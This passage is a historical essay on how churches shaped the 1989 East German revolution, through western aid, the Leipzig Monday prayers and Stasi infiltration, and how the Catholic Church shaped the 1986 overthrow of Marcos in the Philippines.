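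The eastern churches continued to receive western money. By the end of 1956 they were close to ruin, because the state had stopped collecting church taxes for them and had halved its own subsidies. *Den Gegner irgendwo festhalten* (Boyens 1993) describes the arrangement that followed, which officials called Church Deal A. The EKD bought coal, steel, copper and food in the West and shipped them to the East German government, which paid the eastern churches the equivalent in its own marks. The shipments were worth 40 million West German marks (DM) a year. If that rate held until 1990, they came to about DM 1.3 billion, not counting further programmes that began in 1972. The state's own payments to religious bodies averaged 15.4 million East German marks a year, according to fowid's *Staatsleistungen in der DDR 1949 bis 1989*. At the official exchange rate of one to one, the shipments were worth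 more than two and a half times as much.

This benefited the government, which received raw materials it would otherwise have had to buy with scarce hard currency and paid for them in a currency it could print. From 1964 it used the same channel to sell political prisoners to the West German government, an arrangement known as Church Deal B. In *Die Rolle der Kirchen im deutsch-deutschen Häftlingsfreikauf*, Koch shows that staff of the EKD's welfare organisation in Stuttgart handled the shipments, and argues that the churches had started the prisoner trade themselves by buying out about 100 prisoners in 1962 and 1963. Judt's *KoKo* (2013), a history of the agency that earned hard currency for the East German state, lists these church deals among the agency's business, alongside waste imports and oil sales.

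Boyens asks whether the aid helped to stabilise the government. Church Deal A probably did so only slightly. The CIA's *East Germany's Economic Links to West Germany* estimates that over DM 12 billion flowed east, net, between 1976 and 1982, and DM 40 million a year would be about 2 per cent of the yearly average. Boyens doubts that the churches could have survived without the aid, but their income now depended on a secret deal that the government could cancel. The Polish Church's Sunday collections were safer. The East German churches' protection was that the government would have lost coal and copper by cancelling the deal.

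The churches also had legal standing. In 1988 the Evangelical Church had 7,347 parishes, 4,161 active clergy and 44 hospitals. It published five regional newspapers, though the state printed them and could check every issue. Most usefully for the opposition, church activities were exempt from a rule that citizens register gatherings in advance, which Ramet notes applied even to regular meetings of half a dozen people.

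### "Church in socialism"

In 1971 the federation's chairman, Bishop Albrecht Schönherr, said that the churches wanted to be a church in socialism, rather than alongside it or against it. The phrase was usefully vague. It let the churches offer loyalty while implying that the state owed something in return, and church leaders insisted that it did not mean accepting Marxism. Some clergy considered it a sell-out, and the Catholic Church, a small minority in East Germany, rejected the idea altogether.

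On 6 March 1978 Schönherr met Erich Honecker, the SED's leader, after months of preparation. The churches gained access to radio and television, pensions for older clergy, permission to build in new towns that had no churches, and full ownership of a monastery in Erfurt. Officials also began to settle disputes with the churches case by case. Honecker wanted quieter relations than his predecessor had. Ramet suggests that he also wanted an understanding in place before September, when schools would begin compulsory pre-military training.

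If Honecker hoped the 1978 arrangement would keep the churches quiet about military training in schools, he failed. They objected in June, launched a programme called Education for Peace in July, and asked the government in September to scrap the new subject. The government refused, but the arrangement survived. It gave the bishops something to lose and someone to call when the police made an arrest, but it also made them answerable for whatever happened in their buildings.

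Luther taught obedience to secular rulers under most circumstances, which might have led the churches to stay out of the quarrel. Three of the eight regional churches followed him closely on this. The other five had a partly Calvinist inheritance that, in Ramet's view, made them readier to take part in politics. The revolt nevertheless started in Leipzig, which belonged to the strictly Lutheran church of Saxony, and this suggests that inherited doctrine was not decisive. That fits poorly with a simple version of Philpott's argument about political theology, although what pastors preached in the 1980s may have mattered more than what their church had taught in 1530.

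### Groups under church roofs

The churches responded to military training with the Peace Decade, ten days of services and discussions first held in November 1980. Harald Brettschneider, a youth pastor in Dresden, produced a bookmark for it with the words "swords into ploughshares" and a picture of a Soviet sculpture that stood outside the United Nations. He printed it on fleece because printing on fabric counted as decoration and escaped the censor. Schröder (2014), in *The Nikolai Church and Prayers for Peace*, recalls that young people sewed the bookmarks onto their jackets and that teachers and policemen hunted for them. Some wearers replaced the bookmark with a white patch that read "A blacksmith was once here".

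Small peace groups formed in the larger cities from late 1981. By 1983 they had between 2,000 and 5,000 activists and perhaps ten times as many sympathisers. Ramet estimates that up to 95 per cent of the groups had links to a church, although between 30 and 50 per cent of their members were not Christians and some disliked the church. They came because they could meet legally in churches. Environmental and human rights groups followed for the same reason. The Church of Zion in East Berlin housed an environmental library that published an uncensored journal.

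State security officers raided the library on 25 November 1987, confiscated its copying machines and arrested 21 people. It was the first search of church premises since the 1950s, and people protested across the country. Two months later, activists unfurled a banner about freedom at an official parade in Berlin, and the police detained them. Werner Jarowinsky, a member of the party's ruling Politburo, then summoned Bishop Werner Leich, who now chaired the federation. He reportedly complained that churches were turning into "tribunals, lawyers' offices, or prosecutors' offices" and that people there answered the telephone as "contact office" or "Solidarity office". Though hostile, his complaint is a good description of how churches sheltered activists.

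Church leaders often restrained the groups. A Berlin parish turned down some punks who wanted to open a club, though a peace group that already met there let them join. In June 1987 critics who thought the bishops too quiet held a rival congress, the Church Congress from Below, for about 1,200 people. The only place they could legally hold it was a church, and Bishop Gottfried Forck of Berlin let them use one.

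A larger dispute came in April 1989. Protestants in Saxony and Saxony-Anhalt had asked Christians to send in proposals for a series of ecumenical assemblies, and nearly 10,000 letters and postcards arrived, many calling for free elections, free speech and the right to travel. *A Protestant Revolution in Germany, 1989?* (Kunter, 2020) describes how a working group turned these into a text called "More justice in the GDR" (the German Democratic Republic, East Germany's official name). Bishop Johannes Hempel of Saxony told the delegates openly how the state had pressed him over the text. Several senior church figures voted against it, and it passed with 72.4 per cent of the vote, while every other text received over 90 per cent. That autumn, members of the working group joined the new opposition parties and brought some of the text's wording into them.

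On 7 May 1989, groups under church protection monitored the count in local elections. They recorded 2,659 votes against the official list in one district of East Berlin, but the government announced only 1,998 for all of East Berlin.

### The Monday prayers

The Leipzig prayers began after a scheduling mistake brought two church groups, one of teenagers and one of people over 60, to the same small flat on the same evening. A youth deacon suggested that they talk, and the older people learned how hard the state was pressing young men to sign up for years of military service. Together the groups proposed a weekly prayer for peace at St Nicholas's Church in the city centre, at five o'clock on Mondays. Seven people came to the first one in 1982, eleven to the second and thirteen to the third.

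In November 1983 about fifty young people left the prayers and sat in a circle in the market square with candles. They carried no posters and did not chant. Courts sentenced six of them to up to two years in prison. The prayers continued the following Monday. Schröder credits the pastor, Christian Führer, and his superior, Friedrich Magirius, with never cancelling or moving the prayers in eight years, despite heavy pressure from the state.

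The two men did not always welcome how the prayers had changed. From 1987 another pastor, Christoph Wonneberger, coordinated them and let political groups shape them as they wished. Many of the groups' members had no interest in worship. In 1988 Magirius removed Wonneberger as coordinator and excluded the groups. They tried to read out a protest at the next prayer, but Magirius switched off the microphone. When the organist drowned them out, they shut off the organ's motor. The groups then began speaking in the square outside, where people who had applied to emigrate were also gathering.

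Attendance rose quickly after the summer break of 1989. The Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* records that about 1,200 people gathered outside the church on 4 September, some with banners that called for "An open country with free people". Several thousand marched on 25 September, and perhaps 20,000 on 2 October. Police beat demonstrators in several cities on 7 October, the state's fortieth anniversary, two days before the next Monday demonstration on 9 October.

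### Why nobody fired on 9 October

About 8,000 police, soldiers and members of the party's factory militias stood ready in Leipzig. Hospitals had stocked extra blood. The local party newspaper had printed a letter from a militia commander who promised to defend socialism with weapons if necessary, and the SED had praised the Chinese government for crushing the protests in Tiananmen Square four months earlier. The party also sent several hundred of its members to fill the pews at St Nicholas's, where they sat through the prayers.

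Four city-centre churches held prayers that evening, and the clergy asked everyone to stay peaceful. They also read out an appeal for calm by six local figures, including the conductor Kurt Masur, a theologian and three party secretaries. The city's loudspeakers repeated the appeal in the streets. After the prayers, 70,000 people marched, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Prayer for Peace at St. Nicholas Church in Leipzig*.

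The decision fell to Helmut Hackenberg, who was standing in for the district's sick party chief. He telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, in Berlin. Krenz promised to call back but didn't do so in time. The crowd was far larger than the police had planned for, and at about half past six the police received orders to withdraw and act only in self-defence. Krenz called later and approved the withdrawal.

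Historians have found no written order to fire. The leaders in Berlin wanted the demonstration stopped, but neither they nor Hackenberg would take responsibility for a massacre. Some militiamen had refused to turn out, and conscripts had relatives in the crowd. The marchers also gave the police no excuse to use force. The churches' influence is most plausible here, although it cannot be separated from the effect of the crowd's size. All of these restraints depended on people who could hesitate, and automated forces might not.

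### How the crowds grew

No organisation had called the 70,000 protesters into the streets. The best-known explanation of why they came is Susanne Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), which examined 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, grouped into five cycles of protest. Lohmann, a political scientist, treats them as an informational cascade, in which people act partly on what they learn from the actions of others. Many East Germans privately thought badly of the government but knew little about what others thought, and each Monday's turnout gave everyone some evidence of how widely their view was shared.

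In this theory, the size of a crowd matters less than how far it differs from the turnout people expected. It also matters who comes. Neighbours learn much more from a march of dentists and tram drivers than from one of fifty well-known dissidents, which tells them little because dissidents always march.

As a simplified example of what the church contributed, suppose a town has 1,000 people who dislike the government, and each decides whether to join the protest based on the size of last Monday's crowd.

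| Number of people | They join if last Monday's crowd was at least | Crowd once they have joined |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 (they come to pray) | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 50 | 30 | 80 |
| 120 | 80 | 200 |
| 300 | 200 | 500 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

By the sixth Monday, all 1,000 people are protesting. Without the prayers, each of the ten people who came to pray would want to see at least five others protesting in the square before joining them. Nobody would start, so the crowd would be zero every week, even though all 1,000 people would dislike the government as much as before.

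A prayer meeting brings out the first ten people because it is legal and gives them an innocent reason to be there. Because it is held every week, everyone knows the time and place without a leaflet, and the last turnout helps people predict the next. If the police arrest a few people, the meeting still takes place the following Monday.

But a small change in the table stops the process. If the 50 people in the third row need to see 40 others rather than 30 before they join, the crowd never grows past 30. Leipzig was in roughly this position from 1982 until 1988, with regular prayers but no mass movement. For a mass movement to form, something had to make ordinary people less afraid or angrier.

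Thresholds of this kind ignore that people may consider whether their own participation will make a difference. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) presents a model that includes this. Ten people would each gain 1 if the regime fell, and it falls if at least three of them revolt. Each has a private cost of taking part, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A person joins if that cost is below the probability that exactly two of the other nine will join, since only in that case does joining change the outcome.

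The model has three stable patterns of expectation. In the first, nobody expects anyone to join, so nobody does. In the second, each person joins with a probability of about 3.6 per cent, and the chance that three or more turn out is about half of 1 per cent. In the third, each person joins with a probability of about 28 per cent, and the regime falls 57 per cent of the time. The people and what they stand to lose or gain are the same in all three cases, and only their expectations of each other differ. Under censorship, a weekly meeting with a visible turnout is one of the few things that can change those expectations.

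Lohmann reviewed a book by Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues, who had surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990. They argued that people joined the protests because they overestimated their own influence. Lohmann objected that her model produces protest without that error, and that people who had just won a revolution were bound to remember feeling influential. Opp replied that her assumptions were unrealistic and that surveys reveal more about what protesters believed. Lohmann's point about hindsight is the stronger one. But in a crowd of 70,000 the chance that one person changes the outcome is close to zero, and she concedes that very large turnouts are a challenge for this kind of theory. People may simply have become less afraid as the crowd grew. Dale's *Who were 'the people'?* quotes an anonymous speaker who walked into the Leipzig crowd alone, saw the police and felt no fear.

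The Monday demonstrations peaked on 6 November, at more than 300,000 people. The Berlin Wall opened three days later.

### Informers and the Stolpe dispute

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had 91,000 staff by 1989 and many more unpaid informers. Some of the informers were clergy, as in Poland. Estimates since the files opened generally suggest that a few per cent of pastors informed, but the Stasi was particularly interested in senior officials and the opposition groups. Kunter found that it monitored the ecumenical assemblies and tried to influence their texts. Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer who defended conscientious objectors and sat in church synods, had informed on his clients since the 1960s. He led one of the new parties in the 1990 election campaign until he was exposed days before the vote. The theologian who signed the Leipzig appeal for calm was also an informer.

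The longest argument concerned Manfred Stolpe, a church lawyer who ran the federation's secretariat and was for years its chief negotiator with the government. After reunification he became prime minister of the state of Brandenburg. In 1992 he disclosed that he had regularly met Stasi officers, who had registered him as an informer under the code name "Secretary". Stolpe said he had never agreed to work for them and had used the meetings to get people out of prison and protect the church. His critics replied that he had met the officers secretly, told them about internal church business and accepted a state medal. The Stasi had destroyed most of his file. In 2005 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in his favour in a case about a politician who had said Stolpe served the Stasi, but did not decide whether he had.

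Part of the difficulty is that the churches could hardly bargain with the state without meeting the Stasi. Koch notes that one Stasi officer, Heinz Volpert, dealt both with the lawyer who negotiated the prisoner sales and with East Germany's relations with western churches. A conversation that helped free a prisoner could also inform the secret police. Because money, building permits and prisoners all passed through the same few offices, contact alone is poor evidence of betrayal. That doesn't clear Stolpe, who could have told his bishops more than he did.

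The infiltration may have made church leaders more cautious, and the Stasi certainly learned from it what small groups were planning. It helped little against the October crowds, because most marchers belonged to no group and had no plan for an informer to report. Nalepa and Pop-Eleches found that infiltration weakened the Polish Church's influence on churchgoers' political attitudes. Nobody has shown the same for East Germany, where many of the people who used the churches were not churchgoers.

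### The Soviet Union and the emigrants

Many historians would give more weight to Moscow and the open Hungarian border than to the vigils of October 1989, and they have a strong case, although Ramet writes that the vigils "ultimately brought the regime down". In June 1953 half a million East Germans revolted, and Soviet tanks put down the revolt. No mass demonstrations took place for the next 36 years, although for most of that time the churches had far more members than in 1989. By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev had abandoned the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which the Soviet Union claimed a right to intervene in allied countries where socialism was in danger. Several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers were still in East Germany that October, but they stayed in their barracks.

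Then Hungary opened its border with Austria, and hundreds of thousands of East Germans left within weeks. Their departure emptied workplaces and hospitals, embarrassed the government on western television, and gave those who stayed a reason to demand changes at home. No synod could have organised a withdrawal of cooperation on this scale, and the bishops generally urged people to stay. They also could not influence Gorbachev.

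Communist governments also fell in 1989 in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, where churches had been weaker or more obedient, so East Germany's would probably have fallen without the peace prayers. The churches had little leverage over the government. When it ignored their protests about military training, they had no way to punish it.

Soviet restraint explains less about the night of 9 October. East Germany had enough armed men to shoot into a crowd, and Romania showed in December that a communist government could do so without Soviet help. The Romanian revolt also began outside a church, in Timișoara, where people had gathered to prevent the eviction of a Protestant pastor, László Tőkés. Nicolae Ceaușescu's forces opened fire, and more than a thousand people died by the end of the month. In Leipzig, unlike Timișoara, people had been leaving a church quietly on Mondays and going home for seven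 years, and both the marchers and the police knew roughly what to expect. That may have saved lives, but it is hard to prove from one city on one night.

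## The Philippines, 1972 to 1986

In February 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos ordered an attack on a crowd that the archbishop of Manila had called into the city's streets, but his marines stopped in front of it. In Leipzig, nobody in authority would take responsibility for attacking the crowd. The Philippine Church also had the mass membership that the East German churches lacked. More than four in five Filipinos were Catholic, presumably including most of the clerks who counted Marcos's votes and the soldiers who drove his tanks. But for about ten years of his rule, most of the bishops chose not to use this influence against him.

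### From tolerance to opposition

Marcos became president in 1965, and the constitution limited him to two terms. In September 1972, during his second term, he declared martial law, citing a communist insurgency and Muslim separatists in the south. Many of the people he jailed were senators and newspaper publishers who belonged to neither group. The army closed nearly a hundred publications, seven television stations and 292 radio stations.

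Most bishops tolerated military rule. Radio Veritas Asia's *Philippines’ Cardinal Sin*, a profile by a church broadcaster, counts 46 of the 79 members of the bishops' conference as tolerant, meaning that they criticised the government only over church affairs. Fifteen, mostly younger men, spoke openly against its abuses. The profile gives no source for the count, so it is only a rough guide. Jaime Sin, later a cardinal, wasn't yet an opponent when he became archbishop of Manila in 1974. That year he officiated at a Mass for the twentieth wedding anniversary of Marcos and his wife, Imelda.

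The Church also made a bargain over its radio stations. *The truth shall set us free*, Templo's history of Catholic broadcasting, describes how the army shut down all 17 members of the Catholic broadcasters' federation in 1972. James Reuter, an American Jesuit who headed the federation, got them back on the air by promising they would say nothing against Marcos, his government or the military.

The army suspected clergy and lay workers who dealt with the rural poor of helping the communists, and neither tolerance nor promises protected them. Templo, relying on research by Robert Youngblood, reports at least 22 military raids on church premises between July 1973 and October 1984, four of them on Protestant institutions. In November 1976 the army closed two Catholic radio stations on charges of rebellion that it later admitted were baseless. It also put Reuter on trial for subversion over a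 newsletter. In 1983 the government jailed three priests and six lay leaders on the island of Negros, on charges that CBCP Laiko's *Ecumenical leaders* (2022) calls trumped-up.

These attacks probably moved the cautious bishops more than any change of doctrine did. A bishop who accepted martial law could still object to soldiers ransacking a seminary. A prayer vigil for detained priests became the largest protest against martial law up to that time, according to *Martial Law and the Catholic Church in the 1970s*.

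The religious orders pushed in the same direction. Jesuits, Benedictines and members of other orders answer to their own superiors as well as to the local bishop, so a cautious bishop had limited power to quiet them. The association of their superiors published a critical circular, *Signs of the Times*, until the army closed it in 1976. The bishops moved more slowly. In one joint letter they asked for due process when the government arrested or deported church workers but did not criticize martial law itself, though 17 of them signed a sharper paper. In April 1978 Sin published an open letter about the conduct of an election in Manila, and the bishops' conference, the CBCP, voted unanimously to endorse it, but no uprising followed.

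Marcos formally lifted martial law in January 1981 but kept most of his power. On 21 August 1983, his best-known opponent, Benigno Aquino, flew home from exile, and a gunman shot him dead at Manila airport while he was in military custody. Reporters from the Church's Radio Veritas called in the news from pay phones within minutes, while state media took hours to report it. Radio Veritas was the only station to broadcast the funeral procession, which about two million people came out to see. The station's share of the Manila audience rose from 0.2 per cent to 9 per cent by September.

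Sin gave the homily at Aquino's funeral, and from then on the hierarchy and the street protests moved closer together. Some Filipinos remember the change as coming late and carrying little risk. A retired engineer interviewed by Gregorio in *The Catholic Church's place was at EDSA in 1986* said the Church had stayed mostly silent until Aquino's death enraged it. This is unfair to the 15 bishops and the jailed priests, but it reasonably describes the hierarchy as a whole.

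### Who paid for Radio Veritas

Much of the money for Radio Veritas came from West Germany. Asian bishops meeting at the University of Santo Tomas in Manila in 1958 decided to set up a Catholic station for the continent, and regular overseas broadcasts began in 1969. Wilhelm Wissing, of the German bishops' conference, said that the West German government had contributed 13.5 million marks from 1962 onwards, with the approval of Chancellor Konrad Adenauer. His statement comes from a news item reposted on a radio hobbyists' blog, MT Shortwave's *Radio Veritas* (2009), which is a weak source for the exact figure. The university also identifies the German government and the German bishops as funders.

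Other donors helped keep the station running. SEDOS, a Catholic missionary research centre in Rome, lists the German church agencies Missio and Misereor and the Vatican's department for missions. In Independent Catholic News' *Archive interview with Cardinal Jaime Sin*, conducted in March 1986, Sin said the Knights of Columbus, an American Catholic society, had given him the transmitters. He had been in Manila only since 1974, so he probably meant newer equipment than the Germans had paid for.

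The founders wanted the station to counter communism in Asia, a purpose Marcos could hardly have objected to. Foreign money gave the Philippine Church a 50-kilowatt transmitter that reached most of the country. Parish collections might never have paid for one. But Marcos could silence a transmitter much more easily than close thousands of parishes.

The Church also owned shares in some of the country's largest companies. The Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Church ownership of stocks* lists holdings by several archdioceses in the Bank of the Philippine Islands, Philippine Airlines and the brewer San Miguel. People believe the Spanish friars handed these shares down. By the end of 2014 the Manila archdiocese's shares were worth more than 30 billion pesos, nearly all of it in Bank of the Philippine Islands stock, according to the news site Rappler. Nobody outside the Church can give a reliable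 figure for 1986. Rufo (2015), in *Can we know how rich the Catholic Church is?*, found that the archdiocese had last filed a financial statement in 1985.

This wealth made the bishops independent of a state salary, but it was less secure than the Polish Church's Sunday collections because a government can freeze a shareholding with one order. Bishops who own part of a bank may also have their own reasons to dislike disorder, which might help to explain the 46.

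### The election and the bishops' verdict

In late 1985, under pressure from the opposition and the United States, Marcos called an early presidential election for 7 February 1986. He expected his opponents to split. Sin said afterwards that he had helped prevent a split by persuading Salvador Laurel, who wanted to run for president, to run for vice-president under Aquino's widow, Corazon.

The government's election commission, Comelec, ran the official quick count. A citizens' group called Namfrel ran its own, with volunteers who watched polling stations and collected the results. Priests and nuns helped guard the polls, and Marcos accused them of illegal campaigning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Showdown between Marcos, Aquino looms* reported that two days after the vote, Comelec had Marcos ahead by 150,000 votes with less than 30 per cent counted, while Namfrel had Aquino ahead by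 more than 700,000 with 46 per cent counted. Since the two had counted different places, the gap alone didn't prove fraud.

Better evidence came from inside the official count. On the evening of 9 February, 35 computer workers, 30 of them women, walked out of the convention centre where Comelec was posting results. Their printouts had Aquino ahead by 46,305 votes, but the public board had Marcos ahead by 152,888, so someone had moved the margin by almost 200,000. Filipinos remember the group as the "Comelec 35", but one of its leaders, Linda Angeles-Hill, told The LaSallian (*Justice of no color*, 2022) that they were permanent staff of the National Computer Center and had little interest in politics.

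They drove across the city to Baclaran church, where a crowd cheered them and American observers met them after midnight. In The Harvard Crimson's *Vote Fraud Mars Philippines Election*, one of the observers, Senator John Kerry, described them as very frightened. Over the next eleven days, sympathisers hid them in a Jesuit house of studies, a retreat house and Camp Aguinaldo, the headquarters of the armed forces. They therefore had protection from the Church and from somebody in the military who was already willing to take a risk for them.

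The bishops then met to decide what to say, and they made their statement public on Friday, 14 February. The Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Bishops Assail Fraud, Urge Nonviolent Protest* (1986) reported its release that day, and the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Valentine’s Day gift from the bishops* recalls its first public reading that night. Some accounts date the statement to 13 February, which is the date on the text and the day the meeting began.

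Only 62 of the 110 bishops attended, and conservatives and activists shouted at each other. The bishops rewrote their statement three times, according to Time. Imelda Marcos arrived at 2:30 on Friday morning to beg them not to publish anything. Pope John Paul II had sent a message that read "I am with you."

The bishops called the fraud unparalleled and wrote that "a government that assumes or retains power through fraudulent means has no moral basis." They said such a government could not command the people's allegiance, and that if it did not correct the wrong itself, the people had a duty to peacefully force it to. They named neither Marcos nor Aquino. Several were uneasy about endorsing a candidate, and one auxiliary bishop of Manila said nobody could declare a president by "a moral estimate".

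In their statement, the bishops denied Marcos moral approval in terms that civil servants and soldiers could apply to their own jobs. Priests were due to read it out that Sunday in churches across the country, so it could reach people without Marcos's newspapers. But the bishops admitted to reporters that they had no plan for what should happen next. The National Assembly, which Marcos's party controlled, declared him the winner of the election anyway.

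### Four days in February

On Saturday 22 February a group of officers called the Reform the Armed Forces Movement tried to seize power for themselves. Their plot failed, and they retreated to two military camps on either side of Epifanio de los Santos Avenue, a highway known as EDSA. The defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the deputy chief of staff, Fidel Ramos, joined them there. At a press conference the two men said that Marcos had not won the election and that they no longer recognised his government. The rebels had few troops, and Marcos could have crushed them.

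Aquino's brother-in-law, Butz Aquino, went on Radio Veritas before Sin did and asked people to meet at a department store and march to the camps. Sin first telephoned convents of contemplative nuns and told them to pray and fast. Then he broadcast his own appeal, asking people to go to Camp Aguinaldo to support "our two good friends". The Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Cardinal Sin calls on Filipinos to support Ramos and Enrile* prints a milder address, timed at 11 p.m., in which he told listeners to stay calm, take food to the rebels if they wished and keep the radio on. He seems to have spoken more than once that night.

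Sin later claimed that a million people were on the streets within 15 minutes, which is impossible to believe. The historian Alfred McCoy put the crowd at more than 500,000, and other estimates of its peak reach two million.

On 23 February Marcos's troops destroyed the Radio Veritas transmitter in Bulacan, north of Manila. Lucenio's *Radio Veritas’ role in ouster of Philippine dictator remembered* reports that Sin told Reuter to set up an underground replacement. Sarah Manapol, a nun who knew the colonel in charge of another station, phoned him and arranged to use its studio. The broadcaster June Keithley went on air from the twelfth floor as "Radyo Bandido", using a frequency close to the old one so that listeners could find it. Nuns with rosaries sat on the stairs below her, so soldiers would have had to get past them to reach her.

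The replacement station's signal was too weak to reach the provinces, but the Catholic stations there all had two-way radios. Young volunteers around Manila reported news over hand-held sets, and Manapol passed it on to the provincial stations. The replacement therefore depended on nuns, volunteers and provincial stations that the Church already had. Its broadcasters also relayed Ramos's orders to his units and told people which tanks to block.

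Marcos ordered a marine general, Artemio Tadiar, to clear the highway. Tadiar's tanks met thousands of people kneeling in the road, including nuns saying the rosary. In McCoy's account, Tadiar's uncle pleaded with him over the radio to turn back, and then his bishop told him, "We're all Filipinos." Tadiar did not advance. Marcos had needed clerks to post his figures and marines to clear the highway, and some of each had refused. If machines had done those jobs, he presumably would not have faced these refusals.

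Air force crews changed sides too. Sister Cho Borromeo told Rappler that as helicopters approached, priests gave the crowd general absolution, which Catholics may receive without individual confession when death is near. People began the national anthem but skipped to its last line because they thought there was no time for the rest. The helicopters flew over them and landed in one of the camps, and the soldiers who climbed out had tied ribbons in yellow, the opposition's colour, to their rifles. The crews must have decided to defect before they landed, so the people praying below had not converted them. Marcos left for Hawaii with American help on 25 February, and Corazon Aquino became president.

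### Slater's explanation

The Philippines is one of the main cases behind Slater's argument about communal elites, the people who hold religious and nationalist authority. They can be surviving monarchs, leaders of a dominant national religion, or people who can claim to have led the struggle for independence. They are valuable to an opposition because a dictator usually has more guns and money than his opponents, who may have the advantage only in symbols.

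A country's history determines which of these elites it has. Spanish friars converted over 90 per cent of Filipinos and governed through the Church. American troops then destroyed the armed nationalist movement, and the United States later gave up sovereignty by negotiation, so no nationalist party emerged to rival the bishops. In Vietnam, the Communist Party led the war of independence and then became the government, which left nobody outside it with comparable authority. In the last step, a crisis comes and the elites who have kept their independence side with either the ruler or the protesters.

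Slater tests this against the usual explanations across ten episodes. Four of his columns are enough to show the pattern:

| Episode | Economic downturn | Stolen election | Side taken by communal elites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand 1973 | Yes | No | Opposition | Uprising succeeded |
| Indonesia 1978 | No | No | Regime | Crackdown |
| Philippines 1986 | Yes | Yes | Opposition | Uprising succeeded |
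| Burma 1988–90 | Yes | Yes | Deadlocked | Crackdown |
| Thailand 1992 | No | No | Opposition | Uprising succeeded |
| Indonesia 1998 | Yes | No | Opposition | Uprising succeeded |
| Malaysia 1998 | Yes | No | Regime | Crackdown |
| Burma 2007 | Yes | No | Deadlocked | Crackdown |
| Singapore | No | No | Regime | No mass protest |
| Vietnam | Yes | No | Regime | No mass protest |

In Slater's table, only the side that elites chose matches every outcome. But that is a short-term choice, and his theory is about elites' long-term autonomy. He codes Indonesia's elites as divided in their autonomy in both 1978 and 1998, yet the first protest failed and the second brought down Suharto. If clerics and generals tend to abandon a ruler once he seems likely to fall, the table would show the same pattern even if their support had no effect on the outcome.

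The dates in the Philippines help to answer the objection that the bishops were joining the winning side. They condemned the election eight days before the mutiny, when Marcos still had the whole army and was about to claim another six-year term. Their caution before 1983 is harder to explain, because the Church was about as autonomous in 1972 as it was in 1986. Autonomy made it possible for the bishops to oppose Marcos, but it does little to explain when they did.

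Slater also argues that economic hardship can't explain the protests, because the economy had been in trouble since the 1970s and people rose up only after Aquino's murder. He compares Aquino's death with that of José Rizal, the writer whose execution by the Spanish in 1896 made him the national hero and whom Filipinos had long likened to Christ. The historian Reynaldo Ileto made the same comparison in print in 1985, before Marcos fell, which suggests that it isn't just a product of hindsight. Almost any successful opposition can look afterwards as if it had the right symbols.

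The economic argument deserves more credit than Slater gives it. Two months after Aquino's murder, Marcos announced that the country could not repay its debts, and GDP fell by 7.3 per cent in both 1984 and 1985, the worst declines since the war. The 250 or more demonstrations in the six months after Aquino's death took place during a financial collapse as well as a period of mourning, and nobody can fully separate their effects.

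More direct evidence comes from Michael Pinches, an anthropologist working among Manila slum dwellers who joined the crowd. Many told him they would not have gone without Sin's call and the large presence of priests and nuns. People's memories of their own motives are unreliable, as Lohmann pointed out about Leipzig, but these people had little to gain by crediting a cardinal.

### Soldiers, Americans and the secular opposition

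The split in the army is the strongest alternative to an explanation centred on the Church. UP Diliman's *EDSA People Power Revolution* (2024) correctly places the failure of the officers' coup before Sin's call for people to protect them. He did not cause the mutiny, and without it the crowd would have had no camps to surround. But McCoy credits Sin's appeal with turning a failed coup into a mass uprising, and thinks Marcos's forces would otherwise have overwhelmed the rebels. Probably neither the mutiny nor the crowd would have been enough alone. The bishops' statement may also have made it easier for officers to mutiny, although Enrile and Ramos had ambitions of their own.

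American pressure explains how Marcos left better than it explains the crowd. On 11 February President Ronald Reagan was still withholding judgement on the election result (*Statement on the Presidential Election in the Philippines*, 1986). By 22 February the White House was blaming the ruling party for fraud so extreme that it undermined the election's legitimacy (Reagan Library, 1986). The bishops had reached their verdict before the White House did, but Sin believed that Marcos would have stayed, with much bloodshed, if the Americans hadn't persuaded him to go. This is one of Sin's more credible claims, because he had good reason to emphasise the Church's role instead.

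Rome mattered less in the Philippines than in Poland. Sin said that he had acted on his own initiative, and that when he visited John Paul II afterwards, the pope told him the Church should stay out of political affairs. The pope's encouragement had, however, helped steady the bishops on 13 February. The more important protection was that Marcos could not replace Sin with a friendlier archbishop.

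The Church later got credit for much of what the secular opposition did. Students, business groups and the left had been protesting for years, and Namfrel's volunteers made it possible to show that Marcos was lying about the count. Sister Mary John Mananzan, an activist nun under martial law, told Gregorio that the Church only supported Marcos's opponents and that the people overthrew him. West (1986), in *Mr Marcos Rigs the Poll*, thought just after the vote that the Church had taken over as leader of the opposition. Mananzan seems right about the decade before the vote and West about the two weeks after it, when Corazon Aquino had won over the public but had no obvious way to make Marcos leave. Sin could reach people who had never attended a demonstration, and the priests and nuns in the crowds made it harder for soldiers to shoot.

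### The Church and the second Marcos

Sin, who died in 2005, also used these methods against elected presidents. In 1997 he helped lead a rally of half a million people against changing the constitution, and in 2001 another gathering on EDSA drove President Joseph Estrada from office. Some years later, an official of the Manila archdiocese said the bishops had come to see the 2001 uprising as a mistake that weakened political institutions.

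The bishops who followed Cardinal Jaime Sin have had much less success in politics. In 2012 Benigno Aquino III, the son of Benigno and Corazon, signed a law that widened access to contraception, though the bishops had campaigned hard against it. Rodrigo Duterte, president from 2016 to 2022, cursed the bishops and once called for people to kill them. In 2017 they denounced the killings in his war on drugs, but as a body they mostly stayed silent about his attacks on them until 2019, when they asked Catholics to forgive them for taking so long to respond.

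Five days before the 2022 presidential election, more than 1,200 bishops, priests and deacons endorsed Leni Robredo. Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the dictator's son, beat her with 58.77 per cent of the vote. The Jesuit theologian Eric Genilo argues that politicians have learned since 2012 that they can ignore the clergy's disapproval. He also argues that open endorsements damage the Church's moral credibility when its candidate loses.

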